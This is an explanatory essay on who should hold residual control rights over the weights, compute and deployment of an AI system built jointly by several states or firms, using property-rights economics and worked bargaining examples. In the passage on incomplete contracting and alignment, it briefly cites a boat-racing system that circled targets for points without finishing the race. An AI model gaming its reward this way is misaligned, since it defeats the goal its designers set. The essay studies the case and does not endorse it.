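# Who Should Control a Jointly Built AI? Ownership Rights over Weights, Compute and Deployment

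## What is a residual control right, and why would a joint AI project leave any open?

A residual control right is the right to decide every use of an asset that a contract or law has not already settled. The term comes from an economic theory of ownership that Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed in two papers, in 1986 and 1990, to explain why one company would buy another when the two could simply trade. They argued that no contract can cover everything, so it matters who decides what the contract leaves open. In their theory, that person is the asset's owner.

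The same problem arises when several states or companies build one AI system together. They will have weights (the numbers that training produces, which in effect are the model), compute (the chips and data centres that train and run it) and some way of deploying the system to users. The members can settle much about each of these in advance, but not everything. By the time a question first comes up that their agreement does not cover, some of them may have stopped building AI of their own.

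### A treaty with gaps

Suppose a joint AI project has three members, L, P and Q, of which L is the largest. P and Q each run a frontier (leading-edge) AI programme worth 10 to its owner in some common unit. Both close their programmes to join, which makes them dependent parties, meaning members that have given up their independent ability to build frontier AI. L gives up less, and could still get 20 by itself if the project fell apart. The treaty fixes each member's share of the costs, guarantees P and Q a quota of access to the model, bans certain military uses and requires a safety test before any release.

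Two years into the project, the system proves very good at something the drafters never discussed, such as finding flaws in the software that runs power grids. Someone has to decide whether the project should repair the members' own grids first, warn the manufacturers, or hold the release back. Meanwhile, L's engineers have trained a small, cheap model on the large one's outputs, and nobody can tell whether it counts against P's quota or falls under the treaty at all. A fourth state offers a great deal of money for access. Chips run short, and someone has to choose between keeping Q's hospitals supplied and training the successor. Then a test goes badly, and P wants to stop the next training run while L does not.

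A careful drafter would have foreseen some of this in outline and could have required the parties to consult on dangerous capabilities. Consultation clauses are common in treaties. But a duty to consult does not guarantee a decision, and the drafter could hardly have specified which capability would emerge, how dangerous it would be, or what would follow from a delay. Economists call an agreement that does not specify what happens in every possible situation an incomplete contract.

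Many commercial contracts leave residual control rights open. *Going Headless?* (2026) looks at specialist AI firms that reach their customers through a larger company's platform. A partnership contract can record how the connection works today, but it can't fully specify what happens if the platform changes how it ranks its partners' tools or launches a rival feature.

Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, lists three reasons from the literature why contracts have gaps. A court may be unable to verify the facts a clause depends on. The parties may not foresee an event, or may be unable to describe it in advance. And some clauses cost more to write than they are worth. People may also leave gaps on purpose. *Hart on Incomplete Contracts* (Organizations and Markets, 2013) describes a paper in which Maija Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart argue that explicit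 clauses can make later renegotiation harder. This could happen with access quotas, because once P has a number in writing, P may see any lower number as a loss.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) had already applied the economics of incomplete contracts to AI, but to a different problem. It compares a contract with a reward function, the rule that scores a learning system's behavior. People who design reward functions miss cases, just as people who draft contracts do. For example, OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle the targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore ask how to reward an AI when no reward can cover everything, and they treat the AI like the hired worker in the economics. In a joint project, the AI is instead the property, and the conflict is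 among the states or companies that own it.

One of their observations still applies. Someone hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase the contract never mentions, because courts, custom and the worker's own reputation fill in the missing term. A project among rival states has much less of this support, so whoever has control decides more of what the agreement leaves out.

### The printer and the extra print run

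Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, divide contractual rights into two types. Specific rights are those the contract spells out, such as P's access quota. All other rights are residual, and they define ownership as the purchase of these residual rights. If it costs too much to list every right you might want over someone else's asset, you may do better to buy all the rights the contract does not mention. Ownership in this sense is never absolute, since a firm may own a machine and still need its lender's permission to sell it.

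Grossman and Hart give the example of a publisher and a printer who sign a contract for a certain number of copies of a book, with no provision for a second run. The publisher then learns something that makes a second run profitable. The owner of the press has the right to decide whether to print it, so a printer who owns the press can refuse until the publisher offers enough. Grossman and Hart expect the second run to happen whoever owns the press, since both sides can gain from it and can negotiate easily once the facts are clear. Ownership changes how they divide the gain.

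L is in the printer's position. P's quota is like the agreed print run, and the AI's unexpected skill with power grids is like the second run. If L holds the residual rights over the weights and the compute, P gets the new capability only on terms that L will accept.

Residual control can also reduce the value of specific rights. *Delegation Rights* (2026) deals with AI agents that act inside a person's account on an online platform. The user remains the account holder by contract, but the platform controls how an agent may operate there, and so may determine what the user's right is worth. P's quota has the same weakness. P is entitled to a million queries a day, but L could meet that obligation with last year's model unless the contract forbids it.

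Grossman and Hart think that an owner such as L cannot make a binding promise to use its control sparingly, because residual rights are by definition the powers that nobody could specify in enforceable detail. A list of the occasions on which L may step in would only add more specific rights, and the same problem would arise in any situation the list didn't cover.

Leaving the right unassigned does not help either, since somebody will end up deciding. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers who could hold one such right, the right to decide on uses of personal data that nobody foresaw when the person consented. A company that holds the data will exploit it. The people whose data it is will tire of repeated requests for approval, and a trusted intermediary may have interests of its own or fall under someone's influence. Each option has drawbacks, and the same is likely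 to be true of rights over weights.

### Why a share of the profits is not enough

Grossman and Hart distinguish income from control, so a generous share of the project's income might make P and Q feel safe without giving them control. In their example, an insurance company can sell through employees on commission or through independent agents. They focus on who owns the client list, not on how the sellers are paid. An independent agent who falls out with the company keeps the list.

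In the joint project, P might be entitled to a quarter of the profits but have no say in whether to license the system to the fourth state, or whether to sell anything at all. L could use all the compute for its own military research and leave no profits to share. The formal model in the 1986 paper assumes the same difficulty. Each manager's benefit from the relationship is private and never appears in the accounts, so no contract can oblige one manager to give part of it to the other. Much of what a state wants from advanced AI is private in the same way.

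Some economists reject the separation of control from income. An older school identified ownership with the claim on whatever income remains after a business has met its obligations, because income motivates people. Hart had objected that people can divide income in a way that they cannot divide control. Foss and Foss (1999) reply in *Understanding Ownership* that control can be divided too, as when two drivers share a taxi and each has full use of it for half the week. They add that even in Grossman and Hart's theory, people invest because of the income they expect to bargain for.

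I accept both points, and the second is why control matters here, because a party with control can bargain for more. But neither turns a contractual share of profits into a right to decide. Foss and Foss also object that the theory assumes courts enforce ownership perfectly but leave contracts unenforced. That objection is more troubling when the asset is a file on L's servers.

### How the order of events produces hold-up

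If the members could reopen everything each year from the position they were in before they joined, the choice of owner would do little harm. They can't, because of the order in which things happen. Moore, in *Introductory Remarks on Grossman and Hart, JPE, 1986*, lays out the theory with three dates: a contract about who controls which assets, then investments that no contract can regulate, then bargaining. A joint AI project runs like this:

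1. The members sign an agreement. It lists specific rights and settles who controls the weights, the compute and deployment.
2. They send money, data and researchers. P and Q close their programmes and their teams disperse. What each could get by itself, its outside option, falls from 10 to 0.
3. Something happens that the agreement does not cover.
4. They bargain over it, and each judges any offer against what it would have if the talks failed.

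The second step adds a loss of capability to the economic theory. Moore's managers invest in a partnership, but they don't dismantle anything to enter it.

Hold-up occurs at the fourth step. It means using a partner's dependence to extract better terms after the partner has committed itself, and it requires no breach of contract. L can honor every clause and still demand a price for what the clauses leave out. Moore assumes that the two sides split the gains from negotiation evenly, so each gets only half of any value it adds. Suppose P could send its best research team at a cost of 8, and the team would add 12 to the project's value. The project would gain 4, but P would spend 8 to collect 6, so it would not send the team.

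The damage in this example happens before any quarrel, because P looks ahead. P may also spend on its outside option, which Moore calls feathering one's own nest. For example, it might not fully close its own programme, keeping a reserve of computer chips and a few key people on long leave. P would have less need to do this if it controlled some of the project's assets. But assets are like scarce bargaining chips, a comparison Moore credits to Bengt Holmström, and control that strengthens P's incentive to invest weakens L's. Hart, in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, therefore treats residual control rights like any other good, with a best allocation that sometimes gives them all to one owner and sometimes splits them. Working out how much a bargaining chip is worth requires a formal model of the bargaining, and which ones exist depends on which assets the members can control separately.

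Moore, who helped develop the theory, thinks it puts too much weight on distorted investments and too little on bad decisions at the final stage, because Grossman and Hart assume that bargaining always ends in the best available outcome. Bad final-stage decisions seem to me the more serious worry for AI. The decision whether to halt a training run may have to be made before the parties can agree, in which case the party with control gets its way.

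### Could a cleverer contract make ownership irrelevant?

All of this depends on the parties being unable to write a good enough contract. Maskin and Tirole (1999) challenged that assumption in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*. In the standard models, the parties cannot describe future events, yet they can predict what each outcome will pay them well enough to choose their investments. Maskin and Tirole reasoned that parties who know that much can write a contract about payoffs and fill in the physical details later. They then need only a way to get each side to tell the truth about what the outcome is worth to it.

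Maskin shows how challenges and fines can get both parties to tell the truth. In an invented example, the new capability is worth 50 to P, but P claims it is worth 30, hoping for a low price. L may challenge the claim. P must then pay a fine and either get nothing and pay nothing more, or buy the capability for 40. If the capability really were worth 30 to P, P would choose nothing, and L would owe a fine twice as large for a false challenge. Because it is worth 50, P does better to buy it, which shows that P lied. P can challenge L's claims about costs in the same way, so both tell the truth from the start.

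The contract then sets the price at the announced value plus the announced cost plus a constant. The supplier therefore keeps all of any value its own investment adds, and the buyer keeps all of any cost its investment saves. This removes hold-up, which was the theory's reason why ownership of the press matters.

Renegotiation can defeat this clause. If L's fine for a false challenge went to P, P would turn the capability down just to collect it, so the fine has to go to an outsider. But when L is about to pay the outsider, L and P would both rather tear up the clause and share the money, and if P expects a decent share, it again has a reason to make an honest challenge fail. Hart and Moore (1999), in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*, answered Maskin and Tirole with a model meant to give incompleteness a rigorous basis. By Maskin's account, the parties in that model and in a similar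 one by Segal do no better with an elaborate contract than with none when the possible situations are numerous and complex enough and the parties cannot commit not to renegotiate.

Maskin replies that the fine could be a coin toss in which L either pays P an enormous sum or receives one from P. The average payment is zero, so P gains nothing by triggering the toss, but if L dislikes risk, it will do a great deal to avoid it. Maskin and Tirole also doubt that determined parties are unable to rule out renegotiation.

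As far as I can tell, theorists have not resolved the dispute. Moore calls the missing explanation for why contracts are incomplete the elephant in the room, and the economics site VoxEU says Maskin and Tirole's argument led Hart to move his later research away from residual control rights altogether.

I don't think the objection matters much for a joint AI project. The contract works only if members can assign probabilities to what an unbuilt system will be worth to each of them, and Maskin himself says that this may be too much to expect of real people. It also requires someone who can collect a ruinous fine from L. Finally, sovereign states can always amend their own treaty by consent.

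Control may matter even if the critics are right. Tirole (1999) argues that a theory of complete contracts may still be able to explain ownership and authority, and Maskin and Tirole describe a case in which it would. If at least one party responds little to money and the benefits come from the decisions themselves, the parties will care mainly about who decides, and will naturally write a contract that allocates authority. A state that joins an AI project for its security fits that description fairly well.

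## How does control decide what a dependent party gets when terms are reopened?

When the members of a joint AI project negotiate something their agreement left out, each has to consider what it could do if the others refused. Hart and Moore (1990) model this quantitatively in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*.

Hart and Moore define control more narrowly than the 1986 theory, in which the owner decides every use that the contract leaves open. They give the owner only the power to keep other people away from the asset. The owner of a machine, for example, decides who works on it. For an AI system, this is the power to decide who can run the weights. Anyone who will need access later has a reason to please the owner now. P's ministers might plan their research around what L would like, even if they never take an order from L.

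Hart and Moore illustrate this with a yacht. A chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that a rich customer, the tycoon, would value at 240. The skill is useless on any other boat, and the parties can't write a long-term contract about it. The yacht also needs a skipper, but skippers are easy to replace. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later have to reach agreement with both the skipper and the tycoon, and an even three-way split leaves the chef with 80. The chef foresees this and doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef has to bargain only with the tycoon and gets half, or 120, which justifies spending the 100. The chef gets more in the second case only because the chef needs fewer people's permission.

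### Two dates and a bargain

The general model allows any number of parties and assets, and it condenses the order of events that Moore described into two dates. At date 0 the parties settle control and then invest, each at its own expense. At date 1 the uncertainty has cleared, so they can bargain and write a contract about what to do. Each party can see what the others have invested but could not prove it to a court. Hart and Moore still assume that bargaining ends in the best available plan, so a bad allocation of control does harm only by discouraging investment at date 0.

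Hart and Moore work out who gets what by asking what every possible group of parties could earn without the rest, which depends on the assets the group would control. A rule they call the control structure specifies which assets each group controls. They require that two groups with no members in common can't both control the same asset, and that a group never loses control of an asset by admitting a new member. Sole ownership, majority voting and unanimous consent all satisfy these conditions.

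Let v(S) be the most that a group S can earn with the assets it would control. Each party then gets its Shapley value, which is the average amount it adds over all the orders in which the parties could join. For party i among n parties, this is

B(i) = Σ p(S) × [v(S) − v(S without i)], with p(S) = (s − 1)!(n − s)!/n!

The sum runs over every group S that includes i, and s is the number of parties in S. The bracket is what i adds to the group, counting both i's skills and any assets the group controls only because i belongs to it. If the parties arrived one at a time in random order, p(S) would be the chance that exactly the other members of S arrived before i.

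The order of arrival is only a way to calculate the shares, since in the model all the parties end up cooperating. But Hart and Moore describe a negotiation that would lead to the same division, in which the parties line up in random order and each makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to the next.

### What L, P and Q get

In the project that L, P and Q have built, L adds 60 to any group that controls the AI, and P and Q add 30 each, so the three together can earn 120. Without the AI, L can still get 20 by itself. P and Q get nothing, because each has closed a programme that was worth 10 to it. Now suppose L owns the weights, the compute and deployment. Any group that includes L can use the AI, and no other group can. These are the amounts that each party adds in the six possible orders:

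| Order of arrival | L adds | P adds | Q adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, P, Q | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| L, Q, P | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| P, L, Q | 90 | 0 | 30 |
| Q, L, P | 90 | 30 | 0 |
| P, Q, L | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Q, P, L | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 90 | 15 | 15 |

P adds 30 if L is already there and nothing otherwise. L arrives before P in half the orders, so P gets 15. The formula gives the same result, because P adds 30 to the pair of L and P with probability 1/6 and 30 to the full group with probability 1/3, which comes to 5 plus 10. L gets all of its own 60 and half of what each of the others contributes.

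Suppose P and Q had kept their programmes running. P would add 10 if it arrived before L and 30 if it arrived after, for an average of 20. Q would also get 20, and L would get 80. By giving up their programmes, P and Q therefore get 5 less each and L gets 10 more, while the total stays at 120. P still gets 15, which is only 5 more than the 10 it had before joining. If membership also required P to pay 6 toward the chips, P would have done better to stay out.

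### Who should own the assets?

Under Hart and Moore's Proposition 1, no party invests more than would be best for the group, whoever controls the assets, and parties generally invest less because of hold-up. P's research team, for example, would cost 8 and add 12. If L owns everything, the team increases P's contribution only in the orders where L joins before P. These are half of the orders, so P gets 6, which is less than the team costs, and does not send it.

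The proposition also covers changes of control. If a new allocation raises every party's return on a little more investment, everyone invests at least as much as before and the total does not fall. This assumes that one party's investment never makes another's less worthwhile. In an AI project, one party's investment could strongly affect another's. If P holds back its researchers, L has less reason to build the tools they would have used.

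Under Proposition 2, if only one party has an investment to make, it should own everything. A sole owner can use the assets in whatever group it ends up in, so others can take less of what its investment earns. Suppose P's team were the only investment in question. If P owned the AI, the team would add 12 in every order of arrival, so P would keep all 12 and send the team.

In this theory, investment means a contribution that no contract can specify and enforce. A payment of 6 toward the chips doesn't count, because the treaty can name the sum and anyone can check whether it arrived. If P and Q send only money and L does all the research, Proposition 2 favors giving L control of the weights, compute and deployment.

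Under Hart and Moore's Proposition 6, a party that is indispensable to an asset should own it even if that party invests nothing, as the tycoon should own the yacht. A party is indispensable if, without it, the asset does nothing to raise the return on anyone else's investment. If only L's engineers can keep the AI running but P owns it, a contribution from Q is worth nothing without both P's permission and L's engineers. Q arrives after both of them in a third of the orders, so a team from Q that added 12 would bring Q 4. If L owned the AI, Q would get 6. P gets half the return on its own team in either case, since it needs L anyway, and L's return is lower when P is the owner. Compared with ownership by L, ownership by P therefore weakens the incentives of L and Q without improving anyone's.

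If every party is indispensable to every asset, control has no effect on incentives, because no smaller group could do anything with the assets.

Hart and Moore also identify a case in which an indispensable party makes a poor owner. Parties choose which skills to develop as well as how much to invest. If L is indispensable and owns the AI, P has a reason to train its researchers on problems that matter mainly to L and P, since this would strengthen P's position in a deal that left Q out. If Q owned the AI, P would need to reach agreement with both L and Q before it could earn anything from its skills, so it would do best to choose skills that suited the whole project.

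### What P leaves behind

All of this assumes that contributions are personal, meaning that they raise value only while the party that made them takes part. Hart and Moore explicitly assume that an investment improves the skills of the person who makes it, not the asset. A research team largely fits that description, because P can withdraw it. However, training data and compute already used in a training run are embodied, meaning that they stay in the weights when the party that contributed them leaves.

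Suppose L owns everything and P supplies data that makes the AI worth 12 more to whoever controls it. L could now get 72 without the others, and the whole project is worth 132. P still adds 30 when it arrives after L and nothing when it arrives before, so its share stays at 15 while L's rises to 102. P would have gained 6 if it had instead supplied a team that added 12. When a contribution is part personal and part embodied in the AI, P gets half of the personal part.

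Many contributions begin as personal and become embodied over time. *Appropriability, Investment Incentives and the Property Rights Theory of the Firm* (de Meza and Lockwood, 2003) mentions a scientist whose employer owns the patent on her discovery, and an engineer who trains an assistant to repair a machine before he leaves. P's researchers would do much the same by writing code, recording what had failed and teaching L's staff. If half of the 30 that P adds had passed into the system after two years, P would get 7.5. That is less than the programme it closed was worth, even though both P and L would have kept every promise they made.

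Hart and Moore knew that their results might change when contributions are built into the asset itself. In their example, two people build something to sell. If one of them owns it and takes the proceeds, the other has no reason to work on it, so joint ownership may be better. Their general finding against giving several parties a veto therefore depends on contributions being personal.

### The share and the total

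Hart and Moore rank control structures by the total value that remains after investment costs, so they consider the best structure to be the one that gives the parties the best incentives to invest. They would therefore not see P's 15 as a defect in the arrangement. A dependent party will also want to judge an arrangement by its own share of the value, and the two measures can rank arrangements in opposite orders.

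Under the theory, L should own the AI if only L's engineers can run it, because that gives better incentives. P would then get 15. If P owned the AI instead, L could get only its 20 without P's permission, so P would add 70 or 100 whenever it arrived after L. On average, P would get 45, three times as much, while Q would get 10 and L 65.

The theory can ignore this because it assumes the parties can pay one another when they sign. Suppose the total is 120 if L owns everything, and 108 under an arrangement better for P and Q, in which they get 25 each and L gets 58. L gets 32 more by owning everything, and P and Q each get 10 less. If L pays each of them 12 at signing, all three are better off with L in control.

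This works only if L can pay at signing. Hart and Moore acknowledge that they ignore limits on what parties can afford. L's legislature may well refuse to send large sums to foreign governments for an AI that doesn't exist yet. A promise to pay later out of the proceeds is weaker, because P would have to collect from the party that controls the system. The theory also assumes that parties are indifferent to risk, as Maskin and Tirole (1999) point out in *Two Remarks on the Property-Rights Literature*. A state that joined for its security is unlikely to be indifferent, and a payment that is fair on average may be of little use to it if things go badly.

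Without such payments, P's share can also affect the total. If P expects to end up with 9 after its costs, it stays out and keeps its programme. The project then loses the 30 P would have added, and L loses the 15 it would have collected from P. So even a purely self-interested L has a reason to leave P enough to make joining worthwhile.

The two yardsticks differ most for a member that has nothing more to invest. Hart and Moore show that a party that invests nothing and that the others could replace should have no control rights, provided the parties can assign control by lottery. A member that has closed its programme, paid its dues and now only uses the AI could easily fit this description, yet it may have more to lose than anyone else.

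Control might affect the total even for such a member. Hart's *Hold-up, Asset Ownership, and Reference Points* (2009) studies hold-up caused by uncertainty about what a deal will be worth. A fixed price works well in normal times, but when the value or cost turns out unusually high or low, one side departs from the contract to get better terms, and the two stop cooperating fully. Hart finds that a suitable choice of owner or an indexed price can reduce the temptation to depart from the contract. Access to an AI whose value might multiply within a year seems especially prone to this problem.

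### When leaving ends the talks

In the Shapley calculation, P's old programme is worth 5 to P in bargaining even if P never returns to it. Two papers questioned whether real bargaining works this way. De Meza and Lockwood (1998), in *Does asset ownership always motivate managers?*, found that the standard results hold if managers can pursue other occupations while they negotiate. If taking the best alternative job ends the negotiation, the results are very different, and sometimes a person with an important investment to make should not own the assets he works with. Chiu (1998), in *Noncooperative Bargaining, Hostages, and Optimal Asset Ownership*, likewise found that losing an asset can increase the loser's incentive to invest.

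Economists distinguish inside options, which a party can enjoy while the talks continue (such as a paid job it hasn't yet quit), from outside options, which it can have only by leaving for good. A threat to leave is not credible if the party would get more by staying. With two parties, an outside option therefore changes nothing unless it is worth more than half of the joint total. If it is, the party that holds it gets exactly what it is worth, and the other party gets the rest.

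De Meza and Lockwood's 2003 paper shows how this affects incentives, using a yacht with only a chef and a skipper. The skipper can spend 11 researching a better route, which raises the cruise's earnings from 80 to 100. A skipper who owns the yacht could earn 50 without the chef, or 60 after the research. A chef who owns it could earn 50 without the skipper. Whoever doesn't own the yacht could earn 20 elsewhere. The table gives the skipper's gain from investing, before subtracting the cost of the research.

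| Bargaining rule | Skipper owns the yacht | Chef owns the yacht |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives available during the talks (cost 11) | 15, so he invests | 10, so he doesn't |
| Taking an alternative ends the talks (cost 11) | 10, so he doesn't | 20, so he invests |
| Taking an alternative ends the talks, and the skipper also improves the yacht (cost 16) | 20, so he invests | 10, so he doesn't |

In the second row, a skipper who owns the yacht is paid exactly what he could earn without the chef, and the research raises that by only 10. If the chef owns it, the chef gets a fixed 50 and the skipper keeps the rest, including all 20 that the research adds. In the third row, the skipper also alters the keel so that the yacht can reach more ports. This embodied contribution is worth 10 to whoever owns the yacht if the two fall out. If the chef is the owner, the new keel improves the chef's bargaining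 position, so the skipper will again invest only if he owns the yacht.

The theory's creators have accepted part of this criticism. In *Theory of firm scope*, Hart and Holmstrom (2002) note that taking assets away from someone sometimes improves that person's incentives. Hart and Moore had already listed conditions under which their results would survive other ways of dividing the gains. One of these, which they described as strong, rules out cases where a rise in what one group can earn weakens a party's stake in what another group earns. The second row of the table is such a case, because once the skipper can earn more than half the total without the chef, he has no stake in what they earn together. But de Meza and Lockwood think it implausible that ownership normally weakens incentives, and they expect embodied contributions to be common.

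Laboratory experiments give the distinction some support. Sonnemans, Oosterbeek and Sloof (2001), in *On the Relation between Asset Ownership and Specific Investments*, tested a simplified version of the theory with both kinds of alternative. Investment differed between the two as predicted, but was higher on average than the theory implied, which the experimenters link to reciprocity. In *Specific investments, holdup, and the outside option principle* (2003), the investor was in the position of the skipper on the chef's yacht and should have invested the efficient amount, but invested less. When the outside option was too small to matter, hold-up did less damage than predicted. Rival governments may show less goodwill than people in a laboratory, so the milder results may not carry over.

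In the AI project, the split depends on what L can do while the talks go on. Without Q, L and P can together earn 90. If L owns the weights and the data centres, it can probably keep running the AI and collecting its 60 throughout the dispute. It then gets 75 and P gets 15, as in the Shapley calculation. If the treaty instead suspended everyone's use of the AI during a dispute, and L could get its 60 only by leaving for good with the weights, L would get 60 and P would get 30. P would also keep all of the 12 that its research team added, so it would send the team. On these numbers, a suspension clause doubles P's share, but only if someone can make L switch the system off.

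The same distinction applies to P's old programme. Under the two rules combined, P's share rises from 15 to 20 if it keeps the programme running during the talks. If P has mothballed the programme and could restart it only after leaving, the programme adds nothing as long as P already gets more than the 10 it is worth. Stored chips and researchers on long leave would therefore limit how badly L could treat P, but they wouldn't improve P's ordinary terms.

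If L owns the weights, P's data earns it nothing under either bargaining rule. If the data adds 12, L's alternative rises from 60 to 72 and the joint total from 90 to 102, so P still gets 15 if L can run the AI during the talks and 30 if it can't. To get any return on data, or on compute already used for training, P needs either some control over the weights or payment before it contributes.

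## Which parts of a joint AI project can be controlled separately?

In the calculations so far, L has owned the weights, compute and deployment together, but partners in real projects often divide ownership. In 1964 the United States and its allies founded Intelsat to run a global satellite communications system. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Intelsat owned the satellites, but each member could own and operate earth stations and had free access to the project's inventions and technical data.

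Whether the members of a joint AI project can control its parts separately depends on whether the holder of each part can shut others out, whether one party's use leaves less for the rest, and how long the part stays valuable.

### Weights

The residual right over the weights is the right to decide who may hold, copy, run, alter, publish or delete them in cases the agreement doesn't cover. P's quota sets how much P may use the model, but not whether P may hold the weights or whether L may delete an old version that P's ministries still rely on.

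Copying the weights costs almost nothing compared with training the model, and the copy works as well as the original. L and P can each run a copy without slowing the other down. But each copy may be worth less because the other exists. Two sellers of the same service compete on price, and a military advantage disappears once a rival has it too.

Copying breaks an assumption in the theory. Hart and Moore don't let a group and the parties outside it control the same asset. If α(S) is the list of assets that group S controls, the condition is:

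α(S) ∩ α(everyone outside S) = ∅

The model assumes that two separate groups can't both control the same asset. This holds for a yacht, which can't sail in two places at once, but not for weights, which can be copied. If L leaves with one copy while P and Q keep another, both groups have the AI. L could earn 60 with its copy while P and Q, given enough chips, earned 60 with theirs. Copying therefore changes what each party can expect in bargaining.

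The members could agree that only one copy may exist, which would restore the condition as long as everyone obeyed. But Hart and Moore assume that the parties can enforce the control structure they agree on, and explicitly rule out secret transfers of assets. If the owner of a yacht secretly sold it, the others would eventually notice that someone else was sailing it. But L could send Q the weights and still have them, so P would see nothing missing. Encryption and physical custody can make secret copying harder.

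A party can capture some of the value of the weights without having the file. In distillation, it trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, as L's engineers did with the joint model. Henderson and Lemley (2025) write in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that researchers can distill or steal a model with some ease if it is accessible in any way. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* reports that Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, accused three Chinese developers of trying to extract Claude's abilities. Anthropic counted roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. P could legitimately make 16 million queries in sixteen days under its quota of a million a day. The resulting model would probably be weaker than the original, but P would no longer depend entirely on L.

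Weights lose value when someone trains a better model, which at the frontier can happen within months. A right to one set of weights is therefore worth much less than a right that extends to later models. Microsoft has the broader right in its partnership with OpenAI. Under the contract that OpenAI (2025) announced, Microsoft's rights to models and products run through 2032 and include models that OpenAI has yet to build.

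### Compute

Whoever holds the residual right over compute decides who may run what on the chips, in what order, and who may enter the building, sell the hardware or turn off the power. Compute is much more like the yacht, and Hart and Moore's condition holds for it. Whoever operates a data centre can refuse to run someone else's job, and a chip that is training the successor can't answer queries from Q's hospitals at the same time. The members can divide compute by giving each a building or a share of the hours, but each chip-hour still goes to one user.

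Compute also loses value when nobody uses it, because idle hours can't be saved for later. Newer chips overtake older ones, and in recent years cloud companies have written off their servers over roughly five or six years. The buildings and grid connection last longer, so control of the site may eventually matter more than ownership of the original chips.

Although weights and compute can have different owners, Hart and Moore give a reason to keep some assets together. In their example, a yacht consists of a galley and a hull, each useless without the other. A chef, a skipper and a tycoon can each do something that adds 240 in value, and the chef and skipper can serve other customers if the tycoon drops out. If the chef owns the galley and the skipper owns the hull, each needs the other's permission and gets 120. The tycoon needs permission from both and gets 80. If the chef owns the whole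 yacht, the chef gets 240, the skipper still gets 120, and the tycoon gets 120. Putting both parts under one owner therefore strengthens the chef's and tycoon's incentives without weakening the skipper's.

If only one data centre can run a model, the weights are of little use without access to it. But the data centre can also run other models, and if P had its own copy of the weights, it might be able to rent suitable chips elsewhere. How much P gains from holding weights without compute depends mostly on how easily it can find other compute.

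### Deployment decisions

Deployment is a set of decisions about the model. The members can assign these separately, but some of them bind everyone.

| Decision | What the holder settles | Can each member decide for itself? | When the right loses its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Whether and when to offer the model to the public or publish its weights | No, because nobody can recall published weights | When anyone else publishes them |
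| Access and price | Who may use the model, how much, and at what price | Yes, if members have separate customers and compute | When users find a good substitute |
| Cut-off | When to suspend a user | Only for users who depend on that member's systems | When the user has a copy of its own |
| Fine-tuning | Who may train the model further, and on what data | Yes, on separate copies | When the underlying model falls behind |
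| Specification | How the model should behave, including what it refuses and whose instructions come first | Only if members run separate versions | When a successor needs a new one |
| Successor | Whether to train the next model, when, and how large | Yes, for members with enough compute and know-how | It gains value as the current model ages |

Microsoft and OpenAI have split several of these decisions between them. Their 2025 contract allowed OpenAI to publish the weights of models that met certain capability criteria. Microsoft could pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI) alone or with others, where AGI means AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. But the contract limited how much compute Microsoft could use if it did so with OpenAI's technology before OpenAI declared AGI. OpenAI also had to sell some products only through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. In April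 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI could now serve all its products on any cloud and that Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology was no longer exclusive.

A party's other rights can become nearly worthless if it has no control over the next model. Suppose P has a say over the release, price and specification of the current system, and the treaty doesn't mention successor models. L could respect all of P's rights while training a better model by itself, leaving P with a veto over an obsolete system.

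### The right to send an agent

The members can divide the right of access further. *Delegation Rights* separates out the authority to decide whether account holders must act by hand or may use an AI agent. The paper defines a delegation right as having four limits: the user can withdraw it at any time, the user remains the account holder, the agent can do only what the user could already do, and the right covers only the means of acting. It gives the user no control over the platform's servers or code, no power to transfer the account, and no claim to a special interface for software.

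Who should hold this right may depend on the setting. The paper contrasts a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity over shopping agents with one between the Chinese messaging service WeChat and the AI assistant Doubao. A shopping agent mostly saves its user time, though it may also strain the platform or interfere with its advertising. An agent that reads someone's messages also handles information from people who never agreed to that.

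Moving the delegation right from the platform to the user changes the bargaining even if every other asset stays where it is. In the paper's model, a user, an agent provider and a platform divide the gains by the Shapley value. If the platform can block agents, the user and the provider can earn nothing without its cooperation. If the user holds the delegation right, they can still earn something together, for example by having the agent work through an ordinary browser. If they could earn 12 that way and everything else stayed the same, the user and the provider would each get 2 more than when the platform can block agents, and the platform would get 4 less.

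P could face the same question about its quota. Its officials could not type a million queries a day, so most of the quota would go unused unless P's software could send them. L might insist that a person make each request, and the treaty would not prevent this. The members could give P the right to decide whether its software may send queries without giving it any control over the weights or the data centre.

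The paper favors a compromise in which the platform can't refuse an agent merely for being automated if the agent meets checkable standards for authorization, auditing, data use and traffic. It supports this numerically with simulations that use chosen values, which it calls illustrative. In a joint project, the members would also have to decide who sets and revises the standards. If L held that right, it could recover much of its control.

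### The assets that agreements forget

An agreement about "the model" can leave out much of what the members need to build the next one, or it can cover too much. *The Pre/Post-Training Boundary Should Govern IP in Industry-Academia ML Collaborations* (Bergemann, Ghili and Mekel-Bobrov, 2026) describes a university team that wanted to train an AI negotiator on an online marketplace's records. The first draft of the contract gave the company all the results, software and methods from the research. After months of negotiation, the university kept the equations, architectures and untrained models, and the company got any model trained on its data. The company also got thirty days to check a paper for confidential information before publication.

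Bergemann and colleagues apply the same test to fine-tuned models. If a project fine-tunes a public model on a company's private data, the original stays public and the company owns the new version. Q would therefore own the version it fine-tuned on its hospital records. The test would not settle who owns the joint weights, because L, P and Q all contributed private data to them. Q's version would also contain most of what is in the joint weights, so a right to publish that version would in effect be a right to publish the joint weights.

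The treaty should also mention the training code, which the members can copy as easily as the weights, and the training data. Some data may come with rights that no member can give away. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains, India's data protection law limits consent to a specified purpose, so people keep the right to decide on unforeseen uses of their data. A member that collected records under such a law might need new consent before the project could use them to train a successor model.

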